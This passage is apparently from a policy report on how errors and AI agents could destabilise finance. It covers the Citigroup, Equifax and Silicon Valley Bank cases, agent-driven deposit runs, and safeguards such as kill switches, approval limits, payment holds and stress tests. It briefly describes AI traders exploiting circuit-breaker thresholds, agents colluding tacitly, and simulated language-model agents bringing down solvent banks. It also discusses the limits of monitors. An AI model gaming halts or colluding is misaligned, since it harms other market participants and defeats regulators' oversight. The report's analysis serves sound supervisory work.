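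If two checkers each independently caught 60% of errors, only 16% would get past both. But the Citigroup checkers shared the misunderstanding that had caused the error, so a second check added almost nothing. A simple automatic comparison of the money coming in with the money going out would have worked much better, since Revlon had supplied only the interest and the bank was about to send more than a hundred times that amount.

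Citigroup found the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others, who had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon did owe them this money, and the payments matched the debt to the cent. These lenders relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no reason to know about the mistake.

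In February 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled for the lenders. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, which made the loan worth much less, so keeping the mistaken payment became much more valuable. In September 2022 an appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the rule did not apply to a debt that was not yet due, and that the warning signs should have led the lenders to ask whether the payment was a mistake.

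Citigroup discovered the error in about a day but took more than two years to establish its right to the money. Any of three employees could have stopped the payment before the final approval. Once it had settled, each lender, and then the courts, decided whether the money would be returned. A faster kill switch would have made no difference, because the payment had already gone through by then. The recipients' legal position mattered more in this case than speed, the main factor in the hypothesis.

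The treasury agent's duplicate payments are probably easier to recover, since a supplier that has been paid in full is owed nothing more to set the second payment against. A supplier that is owed money on other invoices could still try to keep the second payment, and one that goes bankrupt may be unable to return it.

### March 2022: Equifax's wrong scores

A wrong credit score takes a longer route than a wrong payment:

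1. A credit bureau keeps a file on each borrower, with their loans, payments and recent applications for credit.
2. Software turns the file into a few figures, such as the age of the oldest account, and combines these into a score.
3. A lender uses the score to refuse the application, or to set a price or a limit.
4. The result goes back into the file. A refused borrower applies elsewhere, and each application leaves a mark. A borrower who gets a more expensive loan has larger instalments and a higher chance of missing one.

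Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, had an error at the second step from 17 March to 6 April 2022. A coding fault caused an older server to miscalculate some of the figures that go into credit scores. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had their scores change by 25 points or more, on scales that typically run from 300 to 850, and that only a small number of them might have received a different credit decision.

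Some people could still be badly off even if both statements were true. A 25-point change makes no difference to someone far above a lender's cut-off, but it can turn an approval into a refusal for someone near it. A woman in Florida alleged in a lawsuit that her score was wrong by 130 points and that she lost a car loan costing about $350 a month. She said she then had to take a loan that cost $252 every two weeks, or about $546 a month.

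A wrong score can also lead a lender to approve a loan at the wrong price. If the score doubles a borrower's estimated chance of default, the lender also doubles what it charges to cover expected losses. The borrower would probably never know, because the offer looks normal and the lender has applied its own rules correctly.

A borrower's usual remedy is to check the file and dispute any errors, but that would not have helped much here because the files were correct and only the score calculation was faulty. US lenders must tell refused applicants which factors counted against them, so an applicant who was told her credit history was too short, when she knew it went back twenty years, might have suspected an error. But she would have been arguing with a lender that had received the wrong score in good faith.

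Only Equifax could correct the scores, and it took about three weeks. The lenders had the authority to reopen the decisions they had made in the meantime. Neither step automatically removes the later effects. If a borrower with an overpriced loan misses a payment, the record of it is accurate and can stay in her US credit file for seven years.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025. Its order covered the faulty code and the inaccurate scores, but much of it concerned how Equifax handled disputes. The regulator found that Equifax had failed to investigate consumers' complaints properly, had disregarded evidence they sent, and had let errors return to files after deleting them. Equifax did not admit or deny the findings. The findings on disputes may be the more useful warning about using AI agents to make credit decisions, because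 the process for correcting errors was itself faulty.

The case is good evidence that one bureau's error can reach many lenders at the same time, but it is not evidence of a credit crisis. There were two other large bureaus, and US mortgage lenders mostly use the middle of three scores. If a borrower's correct scores are 695, 700 and 705, and one bureau mistakenly reports the 695 as 575, the middle score is still 700. A lender that used only that bureau would see 575.

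### If many lenders tighten at once

People who worry about AI in lending usually fear a larger version of this, in which many lenders' agents read the same signal, such as a falling score or a report that restaurants are in trouble, and all cut credit to the same borrowers. The borrowers can't replace the loans, some default, and the defaults make lenders cut further. That last step is theoretical, since nobody has observed it in a case where AI agents or a shared score started the process.

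How far refusals and defaults spread depends on how strongly lenders react to each default. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse to renew the credit of 500 sound businesses, and 100 of these default because they can't pay their bills. If lenders then refuse 2.5 more businesses for each default, they refuse another 250, of which 50 default, and so on, until they have refused 1,000 businesses in total and 200 have defaulted. If they refuse six more for each default, each round is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the process grows until something outside it stops it.

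The first signal was false but led to real defaults, so an auditor who checks the model's predictions against outcomes would find that businesses it marked as risky did default more often. To see the problem, the auditor would need to know what happened to similar businesses that kept their credit.

There is good evidence that borrowers often can't replace a lender quickly, at least in a crisis. Chodorow-Reich (2014), in *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*, studied US companies after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Companies whose usual banks were in worse shape cut more jobs and were less likely to get new loans than companies with healthier banks. But the weaker banks cut lending because they were themselves in trouble, and the study did not examine how a healthy bank's software would react to a misleading score.

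There are also reasons to expect the loop to be weak. A lender with its own data can make money from sound borrowers whom others have wrongly refused. Defaults take months to appear, which gives people time to notice the problem, and a lender can reverse its own refusals at any time. But it can't reverse other lenders' refusals. A central bank can make borrowing cheaper, but in most countries no official can order banks to lend to a particular restaurant. When lenders cut existing credit lines, there is much less time to notice and correct mistakes.

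### March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had taken deposits from technology companies and lent to them for four decades. It had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insured limit, so most of its depositors could lose money if the bank failed.

| March 2023 | What happened |
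|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, after markets closed | The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise more than $2 billion in capital |
| Thursday 9 | Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and the bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of nearly $1 billion |
| Friday 10, morning | The bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals, and California's regulator closed it |
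| Sunday 12, evening | US authorities guaranteed all of its deposits |

Thursday's withdrawals were about a quarter of all deposits, and those expected on Friday would have brought the total to more than four-fifths. When Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, customers withdrew about $17 billion over roughly ten days. The Bloomberg editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that observers have attributed the speed of the 2023 run partly to social media and digital banking.

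The $42 billion could not be recalled once it had settled, but the authorities stopped the $100 billion in time. The main US system for large payments closed for the night, which gave Federal Reserve officials several hours to look for collateral the bank could borrow against. This break worked like a circuit breaker, although it was not designed as one. On Friday morning the officials learned how much more was about to leave, and the regulator shut the bank before those payments went out.

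The bank had made its own position worse by preparing too little for emergency borrowing. By the end of 2022 it had pledged only about $5 billion of collateral at the Federal Reserve, and it had not tested its ability to borrow there that year. To borrow tens of billions of dollars in an afternoon, a bank has to pledge enough collateral and test the process beforehand.

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023. A small number of large depositors, rather than a crowd of thousands, accounted for most of the withdrawals. Most of the 22 banks survived, mainly by borrowing and by paying higher rates on deposits. At Silicon Valley Bank, the ten largest accounts held about $13 billion, nearly as much as all the cash the bank had at the end of 2022.

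### Could agents turn a run of hours into one of minutes?

Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, argued in his November 2026 speech that AI agents could make the next run much faster. An agent could move a customer's money as soon as it noticed a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of distress at the bank. Infobae reports him as saying that if many customers had similar agents, runs could unfold within minutes, faster than banks can manage their liquidity or regulators can step in.

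Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told US bank regulators in June 2026 that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive. However, Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia are obstacles to agents moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon.

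Barr's argument needs four things to be true: many customers use similar agents, the agents have standing authority to move money, payments are instant, and no limit on transfers holds them back. A rough formula combines them:

early withdrawals = deposits × share that agents may move without asking × share of those agents that react to the same signal × share that payment systems and limits let through.

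The bank in the first section has 92 in deposits and 10 in cash. If each of the three shares is one half, one eighth of deposits, or 11.5, leaves before anyone can respond, and the bank runs out of cash. With time to sell loans, it could have paid out up to 42. A fast run therefore becomes dangerous at about 11% of deposits instead of 46%, because the bank can use only the cash it has on hand.

The formula also supports the sceptics for now. If agents have standing authority over 5% of deposits, they can withdraw at most 4.6, even if they all leave in the same second and nothing limits them. Most products for ordinary customers still require a person to approve a payment, so 5% may well be too high today. But the share of households with agents is the wrong number to watch, because a few large depositors can start a run, and ten company treasuries with the same software could matter more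 than a million households.

Instant payment is the assumption closest to being met. In the US, the privately run RTP network has accepted payments of up to $10 million each, at any hour, since February 2025. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments around the clock since October 2025. A company could move $500 million over RTP in 50 payments if its bank set no lower limit. Such a network has no overnight break like the one that kept a further $100 billion from being withdrawn from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

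The assumption about transfer limits is the easiest for a bank to change, and Barr asked for technical limits on what agents can do. But a customer who learns that she can withdraw only a tenth of her money per day has a reason to start earlier. A bank also cannot refuse to pay depositors who are entitled to their money, because that would be a default. Requiring consent for each action, which Barr also wants, would remove the second assumption and restore some inertia, because many customers would be asleep when asked.

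Barr mentioned two signals that agents react to, better rates and signs of distress, and these lead to different events. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, from the US asset manager Apollo, compares an average rate of 0.1% on US checking accounts with 3.3% to 5.0% elsewhere. On $10,000, a checking account would earn $10 a year and the alternatives at least $330. This gives an agent a reason to move money even from a sound bank, and deposit insurance does nothing to discourage it.

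A bank can respond to this kind of withdrawal by raising its deposit rate, but that may weaken it. If the bank in the example had to raise the rate on all its deposits from 0.1% to 3.3%, its interest bill would rise by 2.9 a year, more than a third of its capital of 8. It could recover some of this only gradually, as old loans were repaid and it made new ones at higher rates. So agents' seemingly harmless search for yield could, over a year or two, weaken a bank enough to give them a real reason to run.

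An agent that places cash wherever the rate is best does much the same job as a deposit broker, so evidence on how brokered deposits behaved in 2023 could help here. But Graham (2026), in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, argues that the US deposit insurer's recent analysis does not answer important questions about regulators' assumptions on such deposits.

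False signals are more worrying. Leonardo Badea, first deputy governor of Romania's central bank, has warned that a cyberattack could block customers' access to their accounts, and that people who get no clear explanation may fear for their savings. Adevărul's *O bancă poate ajunge în pragul falimentului în doar câteva ore* reports this as a danger even for solvent banks. An agent that mistook failed logins for a sign of distress could withdraw its customer's money, and other customers' agents would have seen the same failed logins. In most of the simulated bank runs described earlier, language models brought down a solvent bank without any outage.

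Money that leaves one bank normally arrives at another, as in the ring of four banks. If the receiving banks lend the deposits back, or the central bank lends in their place, the money keeps circulating and the first bank can pay. Most of the 22 banks survived in roughly this way in 2023. The loans took hours or days to arrange, so in a run that lasts minutes they would have to be ready in advance. Deposits moved into a central bank digital currency, which is central bank money the public can hold, would leave the commercial banks altogether. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) notes that some central banks are considering caps on such accounts for this reason, and that there is no single remedy for fast runs.

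Agents might also return deposits to a bank faster than people would. After the guarantee of March 2023, a treasurer who had spent two days getting her company's money out was reluctant to put it back. An agent that chose banks only on safety and yield could return the money within minutes of the announcement. But by then the bank might have sold its bonds at a loss to pay the withdrawals, or a regulator might have closed it.

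## Safeguards: evidence on halts, human approval and separation

Exchanges have had automatic trading halts since the late 1980s, so halts have a longer record than anything else regulators are considering for AI agents. Some badly designed halts seem to have sped up the falls they were meant to stop. Most of the other safeguards have hardly any record with AI agents.

### Stopping the market

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a question for the Bank's research, not as a proposal.

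Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, whatever caused them to move. They usually have a first threshold that pauses trading and a further one that pauses it again or ends it for the day. The distance between the two seems to matter:

| Market | First halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | Fall of 4.5% | 7.1% | Reached within 25 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | Fall of 5% | 7% | Reached within about 7 minutes |
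| China, 7 January 2016 | Fall of 5% | 7% | Reached within about 2 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | Fall of 7% | 13% | Never reached |

When trading resumed in China, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. That gave them a reason to sell at once. Economists call this the magnet effect. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January, after four trading days, and share prices rose by about 2% the next day.

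The circuit breaker was probably not the only cause of the fall in Chinese share prices. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The regulator announced new limits on those sales on the same day that it suspended the circuit breaker, so the suspension may not fully explain the recovery. The four US halts in 2020 show that a halt need not cause panic, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

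Halting some securities but not others can disrupt the trading that keeps their prices in line. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. With many of the shares halted, they could not do this safely, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

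Switching off a faulty AI model would also require knowing which trading algorithms use it. Trading firms in the EU already record which algorithm made each trading decision, but not which foundation model it runs on. A regulator who suspected one model would therefore have to stop every algorithm or, while prices fell, ask each firm which models it uses.

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening, but he expects AI traders to learn to exploit them. If trading halts after a 7% fall, an agent could sell heavily when the fall reaches 6.8% to trigger the halt, trapping rivals in their positions while it prepares for the auction that reopens trading.

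Brunnermeier's objection to a kill switch is stronger. Suppose a dealer's agent has bought shares worth 50 million euros from clients and is selling futures to protect against a fall. If the switch stops it after 20 million, the dealer has 30 million euros of unprotected shares, and a 5% fall costs it 1.5 million. Other firms would be in the same position, and the agents that normally buy and sell throughout the day would be gone. He thinks human traders could no more replace them than cash could replace electronic payments. Danielsson has similar doubts, because nobody may know how the system would work with one of its main parts switched off.

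The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February also record that members of the AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and academia convened by UK regulators, asked whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. The minutes for June (2026) record a member's suggestion of kill switches for consumers' agents that drive customer behaviour at scale. Such a switch could slow a deposit run, but it would also stop customers' rent payments unless it could distinguish them from withdrawals that are part of the run.

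A kill switch can be partial or gradual. It could block new positions while letting the dealer's agent finish selling its futures, or hand the agent's work to staff in stages. The simple rules that control this would have to run outside the agent, since a faulty agent may fail to identify which of its trades reduce risk.

### Approval and limits

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has published the most detailed official list of controls on agents. Its June 2026 draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that firms:

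- prohibit some actions outright and require human approval for other high-risk ones;
- require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value;
- keep agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- limit an agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until the firm is confident that the contact is safe.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and recommends clear, risk-based triggers for approval. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. A threshold based only on payment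 value would therefore not satisfy the guidance, because a small payment by an agent that nobody understands might need approval when a larger routine payment does not.

The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that they don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An agent's behaviour can also change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to the final guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A year without mistakes is therefore a weaker reason to raise an agent's approval limit than an employee's, especially if the supplier has recently replaced the agent's model.

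The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use it to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations.

There is little direct evidence on how many errors these controls would stop. The draft illustrates its practices with case studies from financial firms, which are weaker evidence than a trial with planted errors would be. It also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends, but when errors are rare, approval rates differ little between careful and careless reviewers. If 5 of 1,000 payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 995 and one who never looks approves 1,000. Adding 50 planted errors would make the difference clear, because the perfect reviewer would still approve 995 and the other would approve 1,050.

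Approving every action would overwhelm reviewers, as in the earlier approval queue example, and Breeden called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". A limit on total payments needs much less human attention. The treasury agent could send out 10.2 million euros overnight without breaching its limit of 10,000 euros per payment. If the company normally pays 150,000 euros a night, a nightly cap of 200,000 would limit how much a fault could send out before somebody had to look. The cap would sometimes delay legitimate payments at the end of a busy month. The Citigroup and Knight Capital cases support automatic limits of this kind.

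### When monitoring cannot help

Caps and prohibitions prevent harm, while monitoring is meant to detect it as it happens. In chapter 4 of their paper, Nagaraj and Lee compare the two by modelling guardrails and circuit breakers as a controller with only partial information about what the agents are doing. They conclude that no way of running the controller works better than any other against an irreversible, system-wide event.

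The reason is easiest to see with a constant hazard rate, η, which is the rate at which the irreversible event occurs per year. The chance that it happens within t years is

1 − e^(−ηt).

If η is 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. In the model, better monitoring cannot lower η, so it does not change this result. Limiting how many firms depend on one AI model, or removing an agent's power to take the dangerous action, can lower η.

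Nagaraj and Lee derive this from an assumption they call commit-exogeneity, which is that the controller cannot influence when an action becomes irrevocable. Their first chapter uses a plainer version for a single agent, in which review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the result is most useful as a reason to check whether a real system has a point at which somebody could still stop the action.

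The chapter also derives a limit on detection that firms cannot remove by adding monitors. If ten monitors run on the same model and share a blind spot covering 2% of faults, all ten will miss at least that 2%.

### Holding payments back

A holding period would make the assumption false for payments, because a person could cancel a payment after the agent sent it but before it became final. If reviewers stop a share c of the irreversible events, the hazard rate falls from η to η × (1 − c). If η is 2% a year and c is 60%, the rate falls to 0.8% a year, and the chance of the event over ten years drops from 18% to about 8%.

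The hold has to last longer than it takes someone to notice the fault. In the treasury example, the fault starts at half past midnight and the treasurer arrives at nine, after 1,020 payments. With a four-hour hold, she could still stop the 480 payments sent since five o'clock, but the first 540 would be final. With a ten-hour hold, she could still stop all 1,020, and she would have an hour and a half to find the cause before the first one became final. No hold would help if she mistook the duplicate bills for real ones.

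Delaying a payment costs little in interest. Holding back 10 million euros for a day at 4% a year costs the recipients about 1,100 euros, roughly what the payer gains. The delay is more serious for a supplier that needs the money for wages that day. Longer holds also expose recipients to the risk that the payer will fail before paying. In 1974, the German bank Herstatt closed after its trading partners had paid it in marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed. Banks and regulators have spent much of the time since shortening such gaps.

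There are therefore good reasons not to delay all payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. EU law, by contrast, requires instant payments to arrive within ten seconds. A company can avoid this conflict by holding its agent's payments in its own queue before they reach the bank. It could release routine bills at once and hold only payments that go to new recipients or resemble an earlier payment, which would have caught the duplicates. This would not change settlement between banks.

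Holds on withdrawals are riskier, because customers may try to withdraw before the hold applies. Under US rules adopted in 2014, some money market funds could suspend withdrawals once their liquid assets fell below 30% of total assets. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were close to this level, and in 2023 the regulator stopped tying suspensions to that level. In the simulated bank runs described earlier, an agreement that let depositors leave after one round's notice reduced failures, but depositors had joined it voluntarily. A notice period that a bank announces during a crisis could easily increase failures.

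A hold would not work for most trading, because an order delayed until morning would trade at a different price. Exchanges can instead cancel trades afterwards, but they do so sparingly. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the earlier level. After Knight's accident, they cancelled trades in only six stocks and left Knight with the rest. Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on rules people have chosen, and each cancellation undoes a trade that someone else had relied on.

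### Separate markets and different models

Brunnermeier proposes dividing markets so that people have somewhere to trade if the AI agents malfunction. Slow, simple orders would go to one venue and fast orders, mostly from AI, to another. He accepts that this would make trading less efficient in normal times, but a failure in the fast venue would be less likely to spread, and people would keep their trading skills by using them every day. A kill switch would also be more credible, because the regulator could turn off the fast venue and temporarily let essential trading move to the slow one.

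The slow venue might be too small for this. Suppose it normally handles 5% of trading. If only a tenth of the fast venue's business were essential, the slow venue's volume would still nearly triple, during a crisis and with human traders who did not understand what had gone wrong.

The two venues would also be hard to keep apart. If a share fell to 80 in the fast venue and still cost 100 in the slow one, anyone with access to both would sell in the slow one until its price fell too. A regulator could ban AI agents from the slow venue, but it would struggle to stop people from entering trades that an AI system recommended. So separation could preserve a place to trade without protecting its prices. No exchange has tested separation with AI agents.

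Brunnermeier also suggests holding frequent auctions that collect orders for a short time and execute them all at one price. If the exchange varied the timing of these auctions and published less detail about each trade, colluding agents would find it harder to see which of them had stopped colluding and punish it quickly. This could weaken tacit collusion, but honest traders would lose the same information.

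To counter the model monoculture, he proposes requiring diversity in the design of trading systems. Using different suppliers helps if one of them has an outage, but it helps less with shared mistakes. Chen's tests showed that models from different companies often fail on the same questions. A more ambitious proposal would bar the release of any AI model or AI-based financial product to the public until the supervisor has a more capable model. Foundation models have many uses outside finance, so a financial supervisor that was slow to get a better model could delay all of those uses too.

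Being able to switch models is a less ambitious safeguard, and a firm can prepare for it on its own. But a backup plan that passes a firm's own test could still fail when many firms switch at once. Suppose four suppliers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents in a market. If the largest fails and all its customers move to the other three, those three have to handle two-thirds more work than usual. The replacement model might also behave differently, as the payment tests showed, so a firm has to test it as thoroughly as the model it normally uses.

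### Stress tests for a failing model

Brunnermeier wants stress tests to include a scenario based on the structure of the AI market, most obviously one in which a widely used model fails or its supplier withdraws it without warning. The test would estimate how long a bank needs to switch models, which payments it would miss in the meantime, and how much cash it and its customers would need to get through the delay. Ordinary stress tests check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession.

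In a January 2026 report, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and asked for several of its recommendations to be carried out by the end of the year. It said the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority was exposing the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly. The Bank rejected this description in a letter published in April. It said it was already using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

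By June, the Bank was running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The results could help explain why language models join bank runs in some simulations and ignore the crowd in others. But the experiments use artificial markets, and they do not require any real bank to show that it could cope without its main model. The committee's request therefore seems only partly met.

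The Bank could run a fuller test by adapting an earlier simulation with several rounds, in which financial firms responded to a shock and then learned how others had responded. In the first round of an AI version, the Bank could withdraw a popular model and ask each firm what it would use instead. In the second, it could tell firms that the replacement was overloaded because everyone had chosen it. Members of the AI Consortium also favoured wargames over attempts to forecast particular outcomes.

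UK financial firms already share a library of disaster scenarios for their own exercises, and its 2026 edition added some that involve AI. In one, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. That is worth testing, but a shared supplier can fail without an attack, and its failure affects many firms at once.

Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but the same arrangements could help if a model failed, provided the backup did not use the same model.

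The UK authorities could also oversee the suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate companies as critical third parties if their failure would threaten the financial system, which puts their services to finance under the regulators' supervision. In April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister told the committee the government expected to make its first decisions on designation in 2026, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

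### The case against heavy controls

All these safeguards have drawbacks, and financial firms argue that using too little AI is also dangerous. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, welcomed the FSB's recognition of this danger and asked it to mention defensive uses of AI, such as stopping fraud and scams. The final guidance warns that firms that do not adopt AI may become less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats.

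Requiring human approval could do harm in fraud prevention. Suppose a bank's system stops 500 suspicious payments an hour. At three minutes each, the bank would need 25 reviewers on duty at all times. If the system had to wait for their approval before stopping a payment, stolen money could leave the bank in seconds. The bank should therefore let the system hold payments without approval and have reviewers decide which ones to release. For the treasury agent, it makes more sense to require approval before it sends money, because sending money is harder to undo than holding it.

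Another industry group, the Global Financial Markets Association, argued that regulators should not turn the FSB's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). It wants an approach that is based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral between technologies. The case is reasonably strong, because many of the necessary rules already exist. EU trading firms must be able to cancel all their algorithms' outstanding orders at once. The UK has supervisory principles for managing the risks of banks' models, and an EU law in force since January 2025 covers financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. In its draft, the FSB also tells firms to start from existing guidance on outside suppliers.

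Past failures can support either side of this argument. The US already required brokers to have risk controls before Knight Capital's accident, and the SEC penalised Knight for not having adequate ones. Better compliance might have prevented the accident, but having the rule in place did not. The Bank of England maintained for years that existing frameworks could deal with AI. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes Breeden's speech as a potential shift away from that position. Breeden said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

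Existing rules are weakest on risks that no single firm can see. Five hundred banks could each test their agents, limit their payments and have a backup supplier, yet all use the same model and the same backup. A supervisor that checked the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong. It could find the overlap by asking every bank which models it uses, for which tasks and with what fallback. This would cost far less than a separate market for human traders, and the supervisor would need the answers to tell whether such a market was necessary.
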